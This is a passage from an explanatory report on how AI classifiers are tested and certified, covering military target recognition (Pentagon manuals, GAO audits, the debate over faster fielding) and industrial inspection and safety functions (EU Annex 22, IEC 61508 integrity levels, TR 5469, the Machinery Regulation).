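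The operational test alone is too small to confirm this, because two misses in 40 trials give an upper limit of about 15 percent on the miss rate. The manual allows operational testers to use all relevant data, including results from earlier stages. They could add the 300 developmental trials if their plan allowed it beforehand and the network and conditions were the same. The combined total of ten misses in 340 trials gives an upper limit just below 5 percent.

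Earlier results cannot make up for the network's performance on launchers under netting, where the true miss rate is probably between 23 and 68 percent. The program could approve the network only for launchers in the open, but the enemy chooses whether to use netting, so that restriction is much weaker than a factory's rule about cleaning a lens. It would be more honest to tell commanders that a lack of detections is not evidence that a road is empty. They could also use the network only to add targets for analysts to check, and never to declare a route safe.

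An operational test also measures the crews' decisions, which may be better or worse than the network's. If the drone selects its own targets, the three officials review all the results before fielding.

### Britain, NATO and the legal review of weapons

The UK's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It directs the ministry's organisations to apply five ethical principles throughout a system's life, and each appoints a senior officer to take responsibility for this. The officers' report, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), covers progress since 2024 and the move from policy to practice. Like the American directive, JSP 936 leaves each project to work out its own error limits. JSP 936 covers AI of every kind, so its rules apply to a targeting aid even if the aid isn't a weapon.

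NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and traceability. Its revised 2024 strategy calls for shared testing across the alliance, though members still approve their own weapons. Shared test data might be the most useful result, because allies' vehicles are among the most dangerous to omit. A British network never trained or tested on a Polish rocket launcher might label it as the similar Russian one.

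Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is a treaty obligation, so it binds the states that have joined the protocol more firmly than any of these policies. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. Although the United States is not, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the department intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

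Article 36 prescribes no method for reviewing weapons, and states need not publish their findings. A lawyer reviewing a classifier needs its test results, because the law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A weapon that fired at everything the drone's network flags would hit mostly launchers in a military column, but mostly harmless vehicles on a road where launchers are rare. A review that approves the weapon without stating where it may operate therefore omits the most important fact. Retraining the network can also make a review out of date, so the lawyer should record which version was tested.

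### What auditors found in ten projects

Much of this testing is secret, so outsiders rely heavily on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October, examined how the Pentagon applies its Responsible AI policy. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition. Some of their answers were:

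| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do the requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said they did not |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after release? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

The six projects with known risks may be the better managed ones. Any system that picks out targets carries some risk in operation, so finding none may mean that nobody has looked hard enough or that the project was at an early stage.

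Two news reports describe the four projects' requirements differently. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes them as not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that none of the requirements matched. The six tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction but signals what the department thinks its staff should do. Whether a project's requirements follow the tenets does not show whether the project has a strict limit on false alarms.

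The third answer is the most worrying for a target classifier, because an enemy can change its appearance the week after the classifier is released. But three in ten is a rough figure. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the whole department would run from 7 to 65 percent. The auditors say they cannot generalize from the survey. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials told GAO the real total was probably higher.

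According to EconoTimes, the survey ran from June to August 2025. It therefore can't measure the effect of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy or the June memorandum, both of which put more weight on speed.

The audit also found few people available to help. The office for responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter specifying how often it should, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The Air Force also complained that suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and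 algorithms. Under Manual 5000.101, testers should obtain access to this information by contract. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing.

The office that oversees operational testing has also shrunk, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it in May 2025 to cut its staff from 94 people to about 45. He argued that some of its functions were redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether those under its oversight have met the standards. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so testing can continue. The cuts mainly reduce the number of people outside the services who can question a plan or disagree with a favourable result. Staff numbers can't show whether the quality of the tests has fallen. Better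 evidence would be how many plans the office reviewed and sent back before and after the cuts, and how often weapons failed in service in ways that a test should have revealed.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth said it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to last months and years. He said military AI would be a race in which the danger of moving too slowly would "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The strategy of the same month calls for a "wartime footing" and for commanders to have AI throughout the force. In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its planners aim to have it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

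There is a good argument for faster approval. Rival armed forces are investing heavily in AI, and a weapon that arrives after a battle can't protect anyone in it. Until it arrives, the people working without it make their own mistakes. Slow testing can also make a weapon less accurate in use, even when each test is excellent, because the enemy adapts. If enemy crews start using a new kind of camouflage netting, a developer might retrain the network in two weeks. But if approval then takes nine months, every network that reaches the front will have been trained on an enemy that has since changed its methods.

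Poorly organised tests also cause some of the delay. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reported that problems found during testing had contributed to delays in weapons programs. Tests are meant to find such problems, but finding them after the design has settled costs far more.

### The critics' case

A week after the June memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite of Directive 3000.09. He asked what would protect people if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited operators' ability to use their judgment. Much of the letter concerns the danger to American troops and their allies. According to a summary from his office (Senator Gallego's office, 2026), he asked how the directive will prevent friendly fire and whether the department has considered adversaries who deliberately provoke an accident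 to turn a host country against US bases.

An enemy who discovers a network's weakness may gain more by making it classify a harmless target as hostile than by making it miss a hostile one. For instance, the enemy could send a decoy radio signal from beside a wedding party and film the resulting attack. Tests against an adaptive adversary should therefore include an opposing team that tries to make the weapon attack the wrong target.

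Critics also object that the public can't tell whether the existing safeguards work. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review since its introduction in 2012 (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When campaigners asked about this in 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon needed a review, the reviews were secret, or programs described their weapons as semi-autonomous to avoid one. Draft legislation in the U.S. Congress would address a small part of this by requiring the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, with the reason and expected duration.

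An army may also load the same network, with the same weaknesses, onto 1,000 drones in a day. Testing that seems slow for one drone takes little time per drone when the results apply to all 1,000.

### When it pays to test first

The two sides disagree partly about facts that a program could estimate. Suppose the drone watches 1,000 harmless vehicles a month, and operators working without a network wrongly flag 10. They would wrongly flag 1 with a good network and 40 with a bad one. A six-month test would reliably distinguish the good network from the bad one.

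Holding back a good network for six months costs 9 × 6 = 54 extra false alarms. Releasing a bad one costs 30 extra a month until somebody notices and withdraws it. If p is the probability that the network is bad and D is the number of months before anyone notices, testing first leads to fewer false alarms when

30 × D × p > 54 × (1 − p)

| Months before anyone notices a bad network | Test first if the chance that it is bad exceeds |
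|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 6 | 23% |
| 12 | 13% |

The case for early release is therefore much stronger for a program that can detect errors quickly. After a strike, it often takes a long time to learn whether the target was identified correctly, and three of the ten officials in GAO's survey didn't know whether anyone would be monitoring. A program that wants to release sooner should first show how it would find out that the network was bad. The calculation leaves out missed launchers, and counting them could favour either choice. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. If a false alarm could start a wider war, the program should test first even when the network is much less likely to be bad.

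Shortening the test also changes the result. If the test took one month instead of six, and a bad network would go unnoticed for six months, testing first would be better whenever the chance of a bad network exceeded about 5 percent. Testers could get closer to a one-month test by keeping a large set of labelled images ready, adding to it after each operation, and running it automatically on every retrained network. Manual 5000.101 already calls for automated tests and a growing independent set. Some flights with real crews would still be necessary, and testers would need fresh images regularly so that developers didn't tune the network to the old ones.

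In a 2025 audit, GAO made much the same recommendations for weapons in general. It said the department should involve testers when planning a purchase, test in small, repeated steps, and keep asking users for their views. The department's policies for its most expensive programs largely lacked these practices. The department agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the last, which would have required its testers to plan for continuing feedback from users. The department expects to finish updating its acquisition policies by January 2028, three months after the Autonomous Warfare Command is due to be ready for operations.

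## Standards and evidence for industrial inspection and safety functions

A factory might use one network to reject cracked glass vials of medicine and another to stop a robot arm when somebody approaches. Quality rules cover most inspection and leave the error limits to the factory. A later check may still find a crack that the inspection network misses. Stopping the arm is a safety function, for which functional safety standards set maximum failure rates. If the network misses somebody, the arm may hit them within a second.

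### What misses and false alarms cost

Suppose the factory fills a million vials a year and 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000, are defective. With a miss rate of 2 percent, the network lets 100 defective vials through. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it also scraps 9,950 of the 995,000 good ones, so two thirds of the vials in the reject bin are good.

If a good vial is worth €4 and each defective one that reaches a customer costs €2,000, the factory can compare thresholds:

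| Threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Defective vials let through | Good vials scrapped | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 4% | 25 | 39,800 | €209,000 |
| Middle | 2% | 1% | 100 | 9,950 | €240,000 |
| High | 6% | 0.2% | 300 | 1,990 | €608,000 |

The low threshold is cheapest here, but the middle one would be cheaper if an escaped defect cost less than about €1,600, and the cost of an escaped defect is often a guess. Where a defect could injure a patient, it makes more sense to set a limit on missed defects first and then choose the threshold that scraps the fewest good vials within that limit.

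If people recheck the rejected vials to save good ones, the factory needs a miss rate for the network and the recheck combined. At the low threshold, people would recheck 39,800 good vials and 4,975 defective ones. If they wrongly passed 5 percent of the defective vials, 249 would go back into production, ten times as many as the network had missed.

To show that the network misses at most 2 percent of defective vials, the factory must test it on 149 of them without a miss, according to the formula for error-free trials. To find that many, it would have to inspect about 30,000 ordinary vials by some method other than the network. Showing the same limit separately for cracks, specks and loose stoppers would take 149 vials with each defect.

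### Treating the network as a gauge

Car makers and their suppliers use measurement system analysis to test a gauge before they rely on it. In a typical study of pass-or-fail judgments, three inspectors each judge 50 parts three times, in random order and without seeing their earlier answers. Some of the parts are borderline. The analyst checks whether each inspector gives the same answer every time (repeatability), whether the inspectors agree with one another (reproducibility), and whether they agree with a reference answer.

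Some agreement happens by chance, so analysts often report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule in the car industry treats values above 0.75 as good and values below 0.4 as poor. But kappa depends heavily on the mix of good and defective parts. The network with a 2 percent miss rate and a 1 percent false alarm rate has a kappa of 0.97 on equal numbers of good and defective vials, but only 0.49 on the production mix. A supplier who quotes kappa should therefore also state the mix used to calculate it.

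The procedure needs some changes to suit a network. Each vial has to pass the camera again, at a different angle and on a different shift, because a network with fixed weights will normally give the same output if it is shown the same stored photograph twice. Suppose 25 defective vials pass ten times each and the network misses the defect in five of the 250 passes. If all five misses involve the same vial, it may have a crack that shows only from one side, and a second camera would help. Misses spread across five different vials are more likely to be caused by reflections or vibration.

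Reproducibility here means agreement between production lines, which run the same network but each have their own lamp and lens. Inspectors may not be reliable enough to provide the reference answers. If they disagree on a fifth of the borderline vials, only a laboratory test can show whether the network or the inspector was right.

Such a study can show that the camera and network give consistent results, but it is too small to establish a miss rate. The 250 passes involve only 25 vials, and even if none were missed, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 11 percent.

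### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

Inspectors check that medicine makers in the EU follow rules on good manufacturing practice, and a new annex to these rules, on AI, is in preparation. The European Commission consulted on a draft in 2025 together with PIC/S, through which inspectorates from many countries agree on common rules. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, and it was still a draft in November 2026. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the publication date. Until then, AI falls under an older annex on computerised systems, which was last substantively updated in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review.

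PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers networks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would allow only networks that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. That may change, since EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop held in June and July 2026, includes a question to experts about how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models. A vial inspection network with fixed weights would qualify whether or not the restriction changes.

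For the vials, the main duties in the draft would be:

- **Intended use.** An expert in the process approves a description of the task and of the inputs, including rare ones, before acceptance testing begins.
- **Test data.** The data cover every subgroup, such as each type of defect, in sufficient numbers. Several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests may confirm the labels.
- **Independence.** If the company splits one pool of data, the developers must never have had access to the test share. The company records when and how often it uses the test data.
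- **Reasons.** Reviewers check which features of the image led to each kind of decision, for example with a heat map.
- **Operation.** The company monitors error rates and inputs, and assesses whether any change, even to the vials themselves, calls for a new test.

The draft is stricter than the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 on two points. Under the draft, a physical object used in training must not be used in the final test, even in a different photograph, unless its features are independent. The draft also discourages AI-generated test data, which the manual permits.

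The draft suggests that a network could label a vial "undecided" when its confidence is very low. This is sensible, but the factory has to count those vials. If a factory inspects a million vials a year and 2 percent are undecided, people must examine 20,000 of them, and the network's error rates on the rest will look better than on the full set.

Companies may test a network less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. But they then have to monitor that person's training and consistency as they would for any manual process, and may have to review every output. Bhandari considers this harder than testing the network, because most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that people review consistently.

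### No worse than the inspectors it replaces

The draft annex requires acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the network replaces, but it sets no numerical limit on errors. Many factories will first have to measure their inspectors' performance.

Measuring human inspectors and a neural network on separate sets of vials can give a misleading comparison. If inspectors miss 10 of 100 defective vials, their true miss rate could be from about 5 to 18 percent, so a network that just meets a 10 percent limit might miss defects twice as often as they do. A better test gives both the same vials. Suppose that, out of 400 defective vials, the inspectors miss 40 and the network misses 24, including 10 that both miss. The network alone then catches 30 vials and the inspectors alone catch 14. If they were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the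 network would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The factory should still compare them on each type of defect, since a network that is better at finding specks may be worse at finding cracks.

Bhandari describes a failure in deployment that a test at one site could not have revealed. A European medicine maker used an AI tool to grade the risk of deviations (departures from normal procedure). Each grade looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When consultants compared sites, they found that one had never had a deviation graded above medium, although some should have been graded high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, so its reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the tool associated with high risk.

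The tool read text rather than images, but a vial network moved to a new line could fail in the same way. Counting the high grades would have helped, because if 5 percent of deviations normally have a high grade, there is only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 59. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

### When the network stops the machine

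IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety in electronic and programmable systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and a higher level means a lower permitted rate of dangerous failures. *AI at work* (2021) explains that factories mostly use two machine standards derived from IEC 61508, namely IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. ISO 13849 has its own performance levels, from a to e.

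| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent use | Failures per use, for functions needed at most once a year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, reports that train speed control on the Copenhagen Metro is at SIL 4 and door control is at SIL 3.

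An integrity level for a person detector means little without the expected rate of approaches, because the rate of dangerous failures depends on it. If people approach a robot arm ten times an hour and the network misses one person in 1,000, it fails dangerously about once every 100 hours. That rate, 10⁻² per hour, is a thousand times the SIL 1 limit, and to meet the limit the network could miss no more than one person in a million. If somebody approached only once a month, the same network would miss a person about once in 83 years, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within SIL 1 if hardware faults are ignored.

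Using several images of each approach reduces misses less than it seems to, because the errors can be related from one image to the next. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a sign detector for aircraft that confirms a sign only after enough detections in a set of 12 images. Suppose the robot's network misses a person in 10 percent of images and stops the arm after three detections out of 12. If errors in different images were unrelated, it would miss about one person in 180 million. But if one person in 1,000 wears overalls the colour of the floor and is invisible in all 12 images, the miss rate is still one in 1,000. Taking 12 images at ten a second also adds a delay of 1.2 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.9 metres.

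### Rules written for programmers

IEC 61508 treats hardware and software differently. Hardware wears out at random, so engineers calculate a failure rate. Software failures come from mistakes in the specification, design or code, so the standard prescribes techniques such as reviews, structured design and testing, with more demanding ones at higher safety integrity levels.

A network's misses fit neither category well. The same image produces the same miss every time, as happens with a coding mistake, but no reviewer can find a faulty line. The misses look random from outside because the scenes arrive unpredictably. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, observes that developers of learned functions rely less on a specification and more on data than the software part of IEC 61508 expects. Some functional safety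 standards explicitly forbid AI.

IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Zhang and Li took this to mean that the standard can't be used to verify neural networks. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, read the entry as covering only AI that corrects faults in a control system while it is running, which would make the system unpredictable. On that reading, the entry doesn't apply to a network whose normal function is detecting people, because it doesn't correct faults. This interpretation fits the wording better and removes an objection to using such a network, but the standard still contains no method for assuring it.

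### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 offers a way to sort AI systems before deciding how to assure them. One axis is the usage level, which describes how close the AI comes to the safety function. The examples here are for the robot arm:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | The network alone stops the arm |
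| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network reports that a safety scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can decide automatically | An AI tool designs the rule for stopping |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network slows the arm early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
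| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A network counts finished parts |

The other axis is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review a class I system using existing functional safety standards. Class II systems need more than those standards, and known techniques are not enough for class III. The aviation networks that engineers checked at every point on a grid come fairly close to class I. An image network that recognises people would be in class II at best, because nobody can list all its possible inputs.

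TR 5469 is informative and contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to add them. According to ISO's scope, Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, and a paper from October still described TS 22440 as under development, so buyers can't yet require compliance with a finished text.

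### A simple safeguard beside the network

Most factories avoid the problem by leaving the safety function to a simpler device. A light curtain, for example, is a row of beams that stops the arm when anything interrupts a beam. It doesn't have to recognise a person, so engineers can analyse its failures part by part. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites reference values from Siemens for an emergency-stop button and the controller that reads it. Together they have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 170 million hours. The figure excludes failures of the switches that cut the power and cases where nobody presses the button.

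A network can do useful work alongside an independent safeguard. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such a design for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. When hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leakage rate from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before it becomes flammable. An independent emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, closes the valves when the measured concentration reaches the limit, regardless of the AI's forecast.

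In tests on data from a laboratory channel, not a ship, the average error was 0.052 grams per second for the leakage rate and about 0.018 for the concentration. The second figure appears to be a fraction of volume, which would make the error about 1.8 percentage points, nearly half of the 4 percent at which hydrogen can ignite. Such a forecast may be useful as an early warning, but it should not replace the shutdown.

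Flehmig and colleagues classify their AI as level D, meaning it has no effect on the safety function. But the AI is meant to make shutdowns rarer, and TR 5469's examples of level C include a change in how often a safety system has to act. The difference matters because operators who trust a reassuring forecast may delay closing the valves by hand, so that the shutdown has to act more often. The designers would need to include this in the hazard analysis.

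TR 5469 also describes safeguards that leave part of the decision to the network. A supervisor can keep the network's outputs within fixed limits, such as a maximum speed for the arm, or several networks can vote. Voting is the weaker of the two if the networks were trained on similar images and miss the same people.

The safeguard usually reduces output. Suppose that people cross the light curtain 60 times in an eight-hour shift, and each stop and restart takes 90 seconds. The arm is then idle for an hour and a half, or 19 percent of the shift. A network that warned people or slowed the arm early might prevent half of those stops, and its misses would only waste time. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, notes that fences, doors and light barriers protect workers but limit efficiency. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, its researchers Kurzidem,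 Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) add that conventional measures often restrict autonomous machines too much, which is why they are working on person detection.

*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a vehicle for orchards, where there is no room for a fence. Its cameras and laser scanners send their results to a safety controller rated SIL 3. If one channel detects a person and another detects no high-visibility vest nearby, the controller can stop the vehicle. This makes good use of disagreement between channels, but the rating covers only the controller. If every channel misses a child lying in long grass, the controller will not stop the vehicle, even when it is working correctly.

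Better conventional sensors may reduce the need for AI. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* reports on a camera from the German company Sick that monitors a three-dimensional zone and is certified to performance level c, roughly equivalent to SIL 1. The camera measures distances, so it can detect an obstacle without classifying it. However, it will also trigger a stop for a cardboard box, which a neural network might learn to ignore.

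### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which is separate from the EU AI Act, will replace the directive under which manufacturers now sell machines in Europe from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess conformity themselves for most machines. But an outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, as well as such systems built into a machine.

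It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that learned during development and then had its weights fixed. A manufacturer who reads the term as excluding such networks could certify its own person detector. Involving an outside body is the cautious choice, because the consequences of failing to detect a person are the same whenever the learning took place. The rule doesn't apply to a vial inspection network, which isn't a safety component of the machine.

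The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. For a person detector, these records could reveal near misses if someone compares them with data from another sensor. The regulation does not set a maximum miss rate, so an outside assessor will need some other basis for deciding whether a network is safe enough, and engineers disagree about whether one exists.

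### Can a network earn an integrity level?

Braband of Siemens and Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland argue that a neural network can in principle perform a safety function. A hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so the required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on the possible harm and not on how the system works inside. They propose reserving part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the network's errors. For example, SIL 1 has a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so if the hardware accounted for 2 × 10⁻⁶, 8 × 10⁻⁶ would remain for the network. If people approached ten times an hour, the network could miss at most one person in 1.25 million.

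Braband and Schäbe say that demonstrating such a rate from operating experience takes 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Their SIL 1 figure looks too high, since the rule of 3 gives 300,000 hours for a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A hundred identical robot cells could accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months, but would need more than 300 years for SIL 4. The hours count only if the cells have similar surroundings and somebody would notice every miss, and retraining the network restarts the count.

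Their alternative is to analyse the model mathematically, which they illustrate with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number. If each group follows a normal distribution and the cut-off is five standard deviations from each mean, the error rate is about one in 3.5 million. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the true standard deviation is 25 percent larger, the cut-off is only four standard deviations away and the error rate is about one in 32,000, roughly a hundred times higher. For a network with millions of weights and photographs as input, nobody knows the distributions.

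Some practical evidence suggests that certifiers will accept AI at the lowest safety integrity level (SIL 1). *Safer industry thanks to AI* (Invanta, 2025), a supplier's announcement, reports a SIL 1 certificate for a camera sensor that uses AI to detect people near machines and stop the machines.

The company described the sensor as the world's first certified camera sensor of its kind. The certificate applies to the whole sensor, which may include conventional self-checks, so it doesn't show that the network alone would have reached SIL 1. Test bodies are preparing for more such products. In February 2026, the German body DGUV Test issued *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery*, which covers construction machines.

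According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, railway operators use neural networks to predict faults in track equipment, but don't currently use AI for functions that need a higher integrity level.

On this evidence, SIL 1 seems achievable for a network in a narrow setting, such as a cell with steady lighting that people rarely enter. Claiming SIL 2 or above for an image network alone would need far stronger evidence than any of these sources provide, so a factory that needs that level should keep the light curtain. Buyers of a certified person detector should ask how many approaches per hour the certificate assumes, which clothing, postures and lighting the tests covered, and how many different people took part.
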